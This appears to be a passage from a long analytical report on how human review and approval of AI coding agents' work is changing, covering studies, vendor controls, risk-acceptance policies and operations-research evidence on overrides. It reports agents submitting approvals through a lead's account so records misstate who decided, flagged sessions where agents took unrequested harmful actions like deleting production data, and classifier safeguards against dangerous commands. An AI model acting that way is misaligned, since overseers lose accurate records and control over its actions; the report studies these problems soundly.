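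The largest study of review quality, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects from May 2022 to February 2026. Review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in projects that moved quickly to agent reviewers. It did not change significantly in projects that had already relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers.

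Quality did not improve with speed. The study measured quality by the absence of "review smells", habits that may make review less effective. Between 78% and 94% of reviews involving AI had at least one, compared with 69% to 76% of human-only reviews. The difference came mainly from one smell, which is present whenever one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that assigns the same AI reviewer to everything will meet that definition automatically. The study therefore doesn't establish that agent-led reviews miss more bugs.

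More worryingly, it reports that in reviews started by an agent or shared by several agents, the agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases and a person then added one short comment. In one case, the project merged the change after the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

### Elastic's flood of security reports

Elastic, a software company, runs a bug bounty program on HackerOne. In *Agents vs. agents*, Elastic says it received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and attributes the rise to language models. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, which adds up to between 695 and 1,390 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,000 hours in half a year. Most of the time spent on reports goes to ones that Elastic rejects.

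Elastic built a system of agents to triage the reports, sorting them by whether they are real and how serious they are. HackerOne's AI filters the reports first. An agent running on Claude then evaluates each remaining report in eight stages. In the stage Elastic considers most important, the agent assesses who could realistically use the flaw and whether they would gain anything they don't already have. A second agent scores the report before seeing the first agent's analysis, then challenges that analysis. If the second agent fundamentally disagrees, the system stops and sends both assessments to a person.

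The system rejects about 70% of reports at this point. It tries to reproduce some of the others in an isolated copy of the product, and about half of these attempts confirm the finding. The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report, and an attempt to reproduce it adds $0.80 to $4.90. Elastic puts the typical total at about $2.

The result goes to a security engineer as an internal comment. A person decides every external action, such as replying to the researcher, opening an issue for the developers or escalating the report. Elastic isn't comfortable letting AI close reports by itself because it doubts the AI's ability. It also withholds the power to act because outsiders write the reports and could include text meant to manipulate the agent, and this restriction would make sense even with a much better agent.

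Much of the system's accuracy came from rules that reflect Elastic's own experience, such as the rule that access to source code is not a leak when the product is open source. People who know the product can therefore write down part of what makes a flaw matter, and agents can then apply it to thousands of reports.

On 764 past reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. This sounds better than it may be, because most reports are bad. If people reject 70% of them, a program that rejects everything will agree with people 70% of the time and never find a flaw. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

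κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides gave verdicts at their usual rates but independently. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If people and agents each reject 70% of reports, pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.64. If both reject 85% of reports and still agree on 85%, kappa falls to about 0.41. Jarmak gives an example in which 90% agreement produces a kappa of only 0.44.

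Measuring agreement also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although accepting a bad report wastes an hour and dismissing a real flaw can leave customers exposed. On the 300-report sample that Elastic used for tuning, accuracy reached 84% and precision 68%. Precision is the share of the system's accepted reports that people had also accepted. The table shows two mixes of reports that would each produce those figures.

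| Reports people had accepted, out of 300 | Accepted by the system too | Missed by the system | Accepted only by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 79 | 11 | 37 |
| 60 | 23 | 37 | 11 |

The system misses 12% of the valid reports in the first mix and 62% in the second. Elastic doesn't publish the number needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

The human verdicts can also be wrong. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, although security triage may be more consistent than code review. Suppose people wrongly decide 10% of reports. A system that was always right would then agree with them only 90% of the time. A system that agrees with them 85% of the time could be right in as many as 95% of cases, if it disagreed with all of their mistakes, or as few as 75%, if it repeated them all.

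The 85% comes from 764 past reports. Elastic tuned its rules on its whole history of over 3,300 reports and doesn't say that it kept those 764 separate, so the test may have included reports used for tuning. Reports written by AI in 2026 may also differ from the older ones. The system has been running on new reports for several weeks, and Elastic plans to publish its accuracy once it has enough data.

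The remaining 15%, which Elastic says go straight to people, are cases where the system disagreed with an existing verdict. A new report has no verdict to compare with, so the system can flag only the cases where its two agents disagree, and nobody has shown that these are the same cases.

Elastic argues that accuracy affects efficiency but not safety, because a person reviews every report. That is true only if the person would notice when the agents dismiss a real flaw. The engineer now starts from the agents' conclusion, and Elastic itself found that how a report frames a problem is the largest source of mistakes for both people and AI. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also mostly went along with the agent's preference. The system probably saves a lot of work, but some of the saving may come from people thinking less independently.

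### Whether human code review is redundant

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues for letting agents sign off on most changes. He presents no new data and relies on three premises: agents can meet every goal of review more cheaply, having people review agents' code is a dead end, and human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth.

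For Monperrus, the goals of code review are finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of its code. He points out that human reviewers set a low bar, since studies at Microsoft found that they mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep bugs. This is a good point, because agents should be compared with actual reviewers, not ideal ones. His evidence for the agents is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can write fixes, not review them, and METR found that its scores overstate how many fixes maintainers would accept. Monperrus lists a proper comparison of agents and people on known defects as future research, and concedes that until then, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence.

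On spreading knowledge, he argues that agents can explain any piece of code on demand. But a team may not ask for the explanation until something breaks. Careful reading doesn't guarantee understanding either. Developers in Felder and colleagues' study spent twice as long on their plans but scored no better on a quiz.

His list of goals also leaves out whether the maintainers want the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research that found poor fit with the project's direction was a common reason for refusing outside contributions. A maintainer may turn down a flawless feature because somebody would have to support it for years. An agent could predict that decision, but the maintainers have the authority to make it.

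The argument that human review of agents' code is a dead end rests on two claims. There is good evidence from software firms for the first, that review can't keep up. The evidence is mixed for the second, that review gives no real assurance because people approve whatever looks right. The short comments that Zhong and colleagues describe fit this claim, but reviewers in Chen and Stratton's firms wrote more comments per change after agents arrived, and people in the five repositories approved only about a third of the agents' pull requests. METR's maintainers also rejected many patches that had passed every test, so their judgment, though noisy, added something beyond the tests.

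Whether human review is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Let q be the chance that a human reviewer catches a defect the agents missed, L the time lost if the defect gets through, and k the time the review takes. Review is worthwhile when q × L > k. If q is 2% and a defect takes ten hours to repair, a review is worth at most 12 minutes, so a 30-minute review takes too long. If the defect would take 100 hours to repair, the same review is worth up to two hours. Monperrus keeps human review for high-risk changes, which is consistent with this, and he may well be right to drop it for small changes that are easy to undo. But the studies of fixes and reverts don't measure q, because they count the defects that got past review rather than those that human reviewers caught.

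Someone also has to sort routine changes from risky ones beforehand. The wrong type in the GAMESS code would probably have looked routine, because the agent had faithfully translated one declaration.

### Whether agents share blind spots

Agents can review as fast as other agents write, so agent review removes the queue if no person has to read the result. If a person does have to read it, the queue remains but moves faster. If Elastic's engineers needed five minutes for each report instead of 45, they would need about 116 hours for the 1,390 reports instead of about 1,040.

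What a second agent adds to the quality of the result depends on whether it misses different things. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction m of defects. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 30% and their misses are unrelated, both miss 9%. If r is 0.5, both miss 19.5%, and if r is 1, both miss 30% and the second reviewer adds nothing.

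Monperrus suggests requiring several agents, preferably based on different models, to agree before a change goes in. He lists whether related models have the same blind spots as an open research question. Using different models probably helps, but their training data includes much of the same public code, so their misses are unlikely to be fully independent.

Some evidence suggests that even one model can usefully check itself. In Elastic's tests, the second agent caught problems in the first one's analysis in roughly 15% of cases, although both ran on Claude. Elastic sensibly had the second agent reach its own verdict before seeing the first one's. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged work came from the same agent, so an agent can often repair its own mistakes once the problem is known. However, a person may have noticed the problem, and neither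 figure measures how many defects both author and reviewer missed.

People have blind spots too, but theirs are more likely to differ from an agent's. That is a good reason to keep some human review while we don't know how much agents' blind spots overlap. The advantage shrinks when the person reads only the agents' summary, because an error that all the agents missed would not be in it. Monperrus proposes this arrangement for human approvers, who would see a structured account of what the agents agreed on and step in when the agents are uncertain or the risk is high.

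A project could measure the overlap on its own code by planting known defects in a sample of changes, sending the changes to reviewing agents and to people who have not seen the agents' comments, and recording which defects each group missed. It would need to take care to catch the planted defects before release. The project could also use the results to estimate its own q, and repeat the exercise whenever it changed models.

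## Accepting risk and answering for it

Suppose an agent estimates that tonight's release of a shop's payment code has a 1% chance of failing, and that a failure would cost $20,000 in refunds and lost sales. The expected loss is $200. Another week of testing would cost $1,000 in delayed sales, so releasing tonight is cheaper on average. But a shop with $15,000 in the bank might not survive a $20,000 loss that a large retailer would hardly notice, so its owner could sensibly decide to wait.

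So far the agent has only estimated the risk. Accepting it means deciding, with authority, to go ahead despite a known chance of loss, and answering for the loss if it happens. The agent could look up the bank balance and advise waiting, and its advice might be better than the owner's judgment. But the money belongs to the owner, and customers who paid twice will want an explanation and a refund from the owner. An engineer who made the same estimate would also need the owner's permission to take the risk.

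When a manager approves a change without reading it, the approval doesn't verify the change, even if it turns out to be fine, because the manager would have approved a faulty one too. Whether the manager accepted the risk depends on what they knew. If they knew that agents had tested the change, that changes of this kind fail about once in a thousand times, and that the team can undo them within minutes, approving it unread was a reasonable decision based on someone else's estimate. If they knew none of this, they took responsibility for a possible loss without weighing it. The repository records the same approval in both cases, and the good outcome doesn't reveal what the manager knew.

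### Who decided at Bashi AI

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyze borrowers. Its engineering team has a technical lead, Adam Manji, and two software engineers. Manji wrote the study *Who Approved This?* and is also its main subject. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects customer data, and had to explain how each change reached the product.

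The team merged 786 pull requests in the twelve weeks to October 16, 2026. Manji links 657 of them (83.6%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author, and the other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account. Saved transcripts covered 342 of the unmarked ones, and an agent had opened 330 of those. Agents may have contributed to more of the 786, because the engineers also used agents and did not always mark that work.

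The company required every change to the main branch, the shared version of the code, to have a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. From October 3, all 263 merges to that branch, excluding routine bot updates, met this rule. For 192 of them, the approval came from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's marker, so GitHub showed one person checking another's work when agents had been involved in both the change and the approval. The study also found merges that lacked the required approval or test result.

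Agents were meant to submit approvals this way. An agent reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed and approved it as the lead. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded who made each decision, and Manji says this can't be reconstructed, so nobody can now establish how many of the 71 approvals lacked a human decision.

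As technical lead, Manji would probably have to answer for all 71 changes if something went wrong. But there is no evidence that anyone with authority considered the risk, either for each change or for changes of that kind. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production. *Who Approved This?* predicts that an auditor would assume Manji personally approved them, and proposes telling the auditor about the practice and recording who owned each decision.

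The engineers' approvals also involved agents. One engineer said they had agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4. The first engineer said the effort had moved from reading code towards decisions such as whether to block a change or open an issue for later. By this account, the human part of an approval is now largely accepting risk.

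GitHub's record doesn't capture such decisions well. Just after the study period, the same engineer approved two changes on the condition that a particular fix went in first. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals. The changes went in without the fix, so the company took a bigger risk than the engineer had agreed to.

The study covers one small team, and the rule was fully in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered the survey, and had Claude's help with the analysis. But the main counts come from GitHub's records and the agents' transcripts, and they are not favorable to Manji. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and recording decisions somewhere the agents can't write.

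### What the tools leave to people

Vendors also partly decide which steps need a person. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) mapped human responsibility in 121 documents collected by August 2026, covering four coding agents, GitHub's own controls, and the terms and policies of seven providers. Of the 18 checks it examined, 15 must happen before the product lets the work continue. A person performs 12 of those, and software performs the other three.

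| Tool | What a person had to do, August 2026 | What an agent could approve |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Review and merge the agent's pull requests; by default, also approve automated jobs before they run on its code | No pull requests |
| Claude Code | In its automatic mode, approve production deployments and the merging of pull requests that no person has approved; outside that mode, the documentation only advises review before merging | No pull requests in that mode without a person's go-ahead |
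| Devin | Approve each deployment to the vendor's hosting service; review before merging is only advice | No approval role documented |
| Cursor | No general duty to approve before a merge | Low-risk pull requests, up to a limit the customer sets |

Thirteen of the fifteen checks depend on settings, so a customer can't assume they are on. The study describes documentation, and teams may work differently in practice. It is also hard to establish that something is undocumented. When other readers rechecked eight claims that a vendor had not documented something, five were wrong.

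Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that classifies each pull request by risk and refuses to approve any above the customer's limit. The agent also refuses if another AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person. Teams can write policy files for different parts of the code. If policies conflict and neither is clearly more specific, the agent follows the stricter one. Under a Cursor template, the agent approves very low-risk pull requests, approves low-risk ones unless something is unclear, asks for reviewers at medium risk, and never approves medium-high-risk ones itself.

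Setting the customer's limit means accepting the risk, so it matters who can set it. On Cursor's enterprise plans, only administrators can change the limit, but on its team plans every member can. A company on a team plan would need its own rule about who has the authority to set it.

GitHub now lets an approval from Copilot, its AI reviewer, count towards the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, September 1, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Unless an administrator enables it, Copilot leaves only a comment, which doesn't count, according to GitHub's documentation. Administrators can limit the feature to certain files, and an approval lapses when someone adds new code. In late August, GitHub (2026) also extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent.

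In an earlier change, GitHub described a risk and let each repository's administrator decide whether to accept it. Automated jobs that run on an agent's code may have access to passwords and other secrets, so GitHub has a person approve them first. Waiting for that approval delayed test results, so in March GitHub began letting administrators skip it (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

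The contracts assign responsibility the same way regardless of these settings. Farrag and Saber point out that Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it. Cursor also sells a product that does this evaluation and records the result as an approval. Users can delegate the evaluation and still answer for it, but none of the documents describes a record showing that the user carried out the check the terms require. After a failure, a customer could find an approval and still not know whether a person had evaluated the change.

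### Permission prompts and automatic approval

A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject a single action before the agent takes it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, but most commands are harmless, so how they respond to dangerous commands is a better measure of their care.

Anthropic tested this on 1,053 paid testers in a study environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same commands.

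| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers' approval therefore added about half a percentage point of protection, but every prompt was an interruption.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work might refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. That doesn't explain as easily why testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

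Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included a harmful action on the scale of deleting production data that the user had not explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

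Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Cursor has a similar system, now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes it as more lenient when the stakes are low. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions it lets through, so the low interruption rate is evidence that the system is convenient, not that it is safe.

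Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the products. Willison (2026), a software developer who interviewed two members of Anthropic's Claude Code team, reports that the team still reviews critical changes manually. He agrees that constant prompts don't lead to safe behavior, but notes that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of its security. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production systems.

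Approval prompts for every command therefore seem to persist mainly out of habit. Many experienced users had already turned on automatic approval before it became the default. Human approval of production deployments is different because the company may want someone with authority to accept the risk, even if a classifier estimates it better.

Changing a default also changes how people accept risk. A user who clicks "approve" has at least seen the command, but one who never opens the settings may not know that a classifier is deciding. According to Farrag and Saber, Anthropic's consumer terms tell users not to rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy. Few users of an automatic mode can do that for every action while the agent works. But users can sensibly accept the risk of the mode as a whole, provided they know roughly how often it fails and what a failure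 could damage.

### Whether only people can accept risk

A person must make these decisions, the argument goes, because accepting a risk requires accountability and nobody can hold an agent accountable.

Not every risk requires someone to be accountable. Someone who tries an untested program on their own spare laptop doesn't have to answer to anyone. But releasing payment code puts other people's money at risk, and those people can reasonably demand that somebody answer for it. Farrag and Saber cite Bovens's definition of accountability, under which a party has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a board, that can question the party, judge its conduct and impose consequences.

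An agent can partly answer for a decision by explaining why it rated a change as low-risk. Its explanation may be more complete than a tired engineer's, though not necessarily a true account of how it reached the rating. But the agent can't bear the consequences, because it has no money to compensate a customer and no job to lose. The company that runs it can retrain it or switch it off, which might prevent the next failure but doesn't make up for the last one. So under present arrangements, nobody can hold an agent accountable.

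The conclusion still doesn't follow. The premises show that someone has to answer for the loss, but that party need not make each decision, or even be human. Companies pay damages for decisions that no director knew about. A shop owner who has said that refunds under $50 need no approval still answers for the refunds a cashier gives. Similarly, an organization can accept a class of risks in advance through a standing policy, which agents can then apply.

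Defenders of individual approval can answer that accountability should go with control. Farrag and Saber discuss Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A policy that let agents approve changes and then blamed whichever engineer's name was on them could create one. But individual approval can too, because a reviewer with a hundred changes to approve by Friday has the authority to refuse any of them but no time to find out which to refuse. Farrag and Saber cite Romanchuk and Bondar's term for approving without understanding, "ritual review".

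So the objection is a good reason to match blame to control, but not to insist on individual approval. The manager who sets a risk limit should answer for that limit, and an engineer who watches a release and can reverse it should answer for how well they watch it. Neither should answer for a hidden fault they had no reasonable way to find.

A person still has to approve an action individually when no policy covers its risk, for example because the action is new or the possible loss exceeds what the organization has agreed to. Whoever accepts the risk also needs authority over what is at stake. The operators who approved each stage of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign had no authority over the networks they broke into, and a written policy would not have given them any.

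### Accepting risks in advance

Standing policies are older than language models. Farrag and Saber note that teams have used bots for about a decade to merge routine updates to outside libraries, under rules such as "merge minor versions once the tests pass". Nobody has to read the update, but anyone can check afterwards whether it met the rule. Newer policies often let an agent approve whatever it judges to be low-risk, so the agent's judgment determines which changes the policy covers.

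The most detailed account of such a policy is *AI is approving our pull requests*, published by the software company Intercom. The company says that agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main code bases and that over 19% go through with no human reviewer. Separate agents examine each change's stated purpose, logic, safety and other aspects. The system won't approve a large change, and any engineer can ask for a human review. The engineer who ships the change must watch it go live, be ready to reverse it, and answer for the outcome.

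Intercom says that in a pilot with over 100 pull requests, the team did not have to revert any that the AI had approved. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show much. If 3% of such changes needed reverting, a run of 100 with no reverts would still happen about 5% of the time.

The company also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare who wrote the code, so they are little help in deciding who should approve it. People may also have kept the harder changes for themselves. Downtime from faulty code changes is a more useful measure, and it fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. The policy may not have caused that drop, since many other things at the company changed over the same period.

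Other companies draw the line in similar places. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes an agent that is the only required reviewer for a limited set of low-risk changes. The company was merging about forty pull requests a day, and typo fixes waited for the same senior engineers as changes to the barriers between customers' data. Once Anthropic was confident that Claude's risk ratings were accurate, it let teams approve their own projects in security review if Claude rated the launch low enough in risk. Claude estimated the risk, and the team accepted it under a rule the company had set. Elastic, by contrast, required an engineer to decide on every outside action on a security report.

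A policy of this kind also accepts the agent's mistakes in rating risk, and these can matter more than the risks it was meant to cover. Suppose an agent rates 1,000 changes as low-risk and is right about 990 of them. Each of the 990 has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2,000 problem. The other ten each have a 5% chance of causing a $200,000 outage. The expected losses are

990 × 0.001 × $2,000 = $1,980

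10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $100,000

The agent judged 99% of the changes correctly, but the ten it misjudged account for 98% of the expected loss. A manager who considered only the typical low-risk change would think they were accepting about $2,000 of expected loss, when they were accepting about $102,000.

Having people read all 1,000 changes might not be the best remedy. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, it would cost $50,000, so the reviewers would have to prevent about half of the expected loss to cover their cost. A fixed rule that a person must review every change to the payment code, however the agent rates it, could remove most of the danger for far less money. The company could also have people check a random sample of the approved changes to learn how often the agent's ratings are wrong, though measuring a 1% error rate with any precision would take a large sample.

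Small risks also add up. If each of 1,000 changes has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even if a manager can reasonably expect each change to work, whoever writes the policy should expect a failure eventually. The policy therefore needs to limit the total loss as well as the loss from each change. It also needs a review date, because the agents and the number of changes will be different in six months.

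Such a policy can keep risk acceptance from slowing the workflow, because the company decides once what it will tolerate and only the exceptions have to wait. Intercom reports that its slower approvals (those at the 75th percentile) came 6 to 16 times faster in its pilot.

### What auditors and the EU AI Act require

Companies sometimes keep a human approver because they believe an audit requires one. The relevant SOC 2 criterion, CC8.1, calls for an organization to authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. *Who Approved This?* points out that the criterion does not prescribe review by two people. Bashi AI chose approval by a second account as its evidence, and an auditor would check whether the company followed the control it had described.

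Intercom, by contrast, labels each AI approval as such and keeps the review comments, test results and decision. The company says it worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that this process meets the requirements of SOC 2 and of ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Another auditor might take a stricter view, but could at least see which changes an agent approved, which GitHub's records at Bashi AI did not show.

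According to *Who Approved This?*, a draft of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, calls for two trusted persons to agree to changes to protected code. A company that adopted it could not count an agent as one of the two, however good the agent was.

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, and Article 26(2) requires organizations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Farrag and Saber describe them, these duties concern whether people can oversee the system, which is different from requiring a person to approve every action. A standing policy might therefore be compatible with them, but only if the people responsible have a practical way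 to notice a problem and intervene.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It sets a new schedule for the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery and lifts, CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives August 2, 2028.

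Even then, the oversight duties will not apply to most of the work described here, because the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk. A company whose agents screen job applicants will have to arrange effective human oversight of that screening. If a company's agents only write and review ordinary software, these two articles will not require a person to approve each change, though its own policy or a customer contract might.

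## Overriding an automated plan: evidence from operations research

Mathematical planning systems from operations research have set stock levels, routes, prices and staffing for decades, usually with a person allowed to override them. Researchers can therefore study when overrides helped, using far longer records than exist for agents.

A person overrides an automated system by changing a decision it has already made. Suppose a supermarket's system orders 40 crates of strawberries for Saturday, and the manager raises the order to 60 because of a street fair. Overriding differs from approval because the 40 crates would have arrived even if the manager had done nothing, whereas an order that needed approval would have waited. It also differs from verification, since the manager could confirm that the system had correctly calculated 40 from past sales and still want 60.

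A right to override an automated plan seldom delays work, because the plan goes ahead unless someone intervenes. The danger is that someone replaces a good plan with a worse one. For example, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online retailer Zalando, while managers monitor the prices and can change them. The value of this arrangement depends on how good the managers' changes are.

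### Adjusted sales forecasts

Many companies forecast sales with a statistical program and let planners adjust the result. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared over 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

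*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer. The programs mostly projected past sales forward. The planners also had promotional plans, weather forecasts and information about customers, so they could know about a coming sale that the programs could not predict.

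The table shows the median error before and after the planners' changes. It also shows how often the planners chose the right direction, with the changes split into a smaller half and a larger half.

| Planners' change | Error before | Error after | Right direction, smaller changes | Right direction, larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
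| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

When the retailer's planners made smaller upward changes, they picked the right direction less than half the time. The manufacturers' planners were right slightly more than half the time on theirs. Any special knowledge these planners had was not helping them much.

A planner can change a forecast in the right direction and still make it worse by going too far. The change improves the forecast only if actual sales are closer to the planner's number than to the program's. If the program forecasts 100 units and the planner raises that to 130, the planner's forecast is better only when sales exceed 115. At the retailer, half of the upward changes went in the wrong direction and another third overshot, so the median error doubled.

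The retailer's program also forecast poorly. Both the program and the planners were less accurate than assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's. Some of the changes may therefore have been attempts to correct a poor forecast, and a better program would have made them unnecessary.

### Store orders, car parts and packing boxes

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examines supermarkets where an automated system recommended orders to store managers. Data on 19,417 item-store combinations from five stores showed that managers consistently ordered earlier than the system advised. Managers may depart from the advice because they think the system is flawed, or because their incentives differ from its goal of minimizing costs. For example, a manager may know which days leave staff enough time to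 unpack a delivery. Ordering early may then save the store overtime, even if it looks like a mistake when only the cost of stock is counted.

Similar behavior can also come from bias. In a field experiment on automatic ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not recommend. The paper suggests that behavioral biases may be the cause. Order records alone can't show which explanation is right, so one also needs to know how the managers' changes affected costs or profits.

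In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profits at a retailer of replacement car parts where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

This is probably because a new part has a short sales history, so what a merchant hears from garages can add a lot. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, most of what the merchant knows is already in the data. Field data from another large retailer fit this explanation. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could make forecasts worse when they faced pressure from stakeholders or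 had misaligned incentives.

Packing instructions leave less room for judgment, but workers still depart from them. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm specifies which items go into which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers deviated for 5.8% of packages and that the deviations increased packing time. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* distinguishes two kinds of deviation. In "information deviations", the worker knows something that leads to a better solution, for example that a coat will squash into a smaller box. In "complexity deviations", the worker can't or would rather not follow the instructions exactly, and might, for example, take a bigger box because the prescribed arrangement is too fiddly.

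Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized trial, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and the average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. Workers could still override the instructions, so the trial tested better instructions rather than a ban on overrides. It also shows that the old algorithm had not accounted for how hard its instructions were for people to carry out.

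### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon suspects that its warehouse managers are spoiling a good staffing plan by overriding it. The company is testing software that rechecks warehouse staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move to busier areas. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) puts the projected saving at nearly seven million labor hours and $193 million a year. Business Insider reported in July 2026, based on internal documents and messages, that managers kept overriding the recommendations and asking for the controls to be turned off.

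Some of their reasons concerned information. Managers said the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume and pulled workers away from urgent jobs. One asked whether it knew that a tall, heavy man was better at a certain task than a small 67-year-old woman. Others had more to do with incentives. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026), managers especially distrusted advice that might leave their own area short-staffed and less productive. A manager judged on one area has a reason to keep workers there even when another area needs them more.

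IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes an argument in an Amazon document that nobody can measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow it. That is a fair point, because once a manager has changed the staffing, nobody sees how the original plan would have worked. But if every manager has to comply, nobody sees what the managers would have achieved with their own changes. Amazon could compare the plan's results with the managers' by enforcing the plan only on randomly chosen shifts.

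Amazon's planning document instead read, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The company disputes the story's premise. It says it is testing the tools at a few US sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations come from an early planning document.

None of these systems is an agent that can read messages, ask questions and rewrite a plan, so the results carry over only in part. The findings about people probably carry over best. Planners who were too optimistic about a program's forecast will probably be too optimistic about an agent's, and managers will still want to protect their own departments. Findings on how often people beat the system may carry over less well, because they depend on the system, and the forecasts that Fildes and colleagues studied date from 2003 to 2005.

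An agent can also read the promotional plan or the notice about the street fair, which leaves people with less private information. But agents can misread a verbal request when turning it into a mathematical model, so some overrides will correct a misunderstanding. An agent can also defend its plan in fluent prose, which a forecasting program could not. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly went along with the agent, so overriding too rarely may become a bigger problem than overriding too often.

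### How many machines one person can supervise

People can sensibly intervene only in as many plans as they have time to look at. Let T be the time a machine can be left alone and I the time a person needs for each intervention. The number of machines one person can supervise, which robotics researchers call fan-out, is

N = T/I + 1

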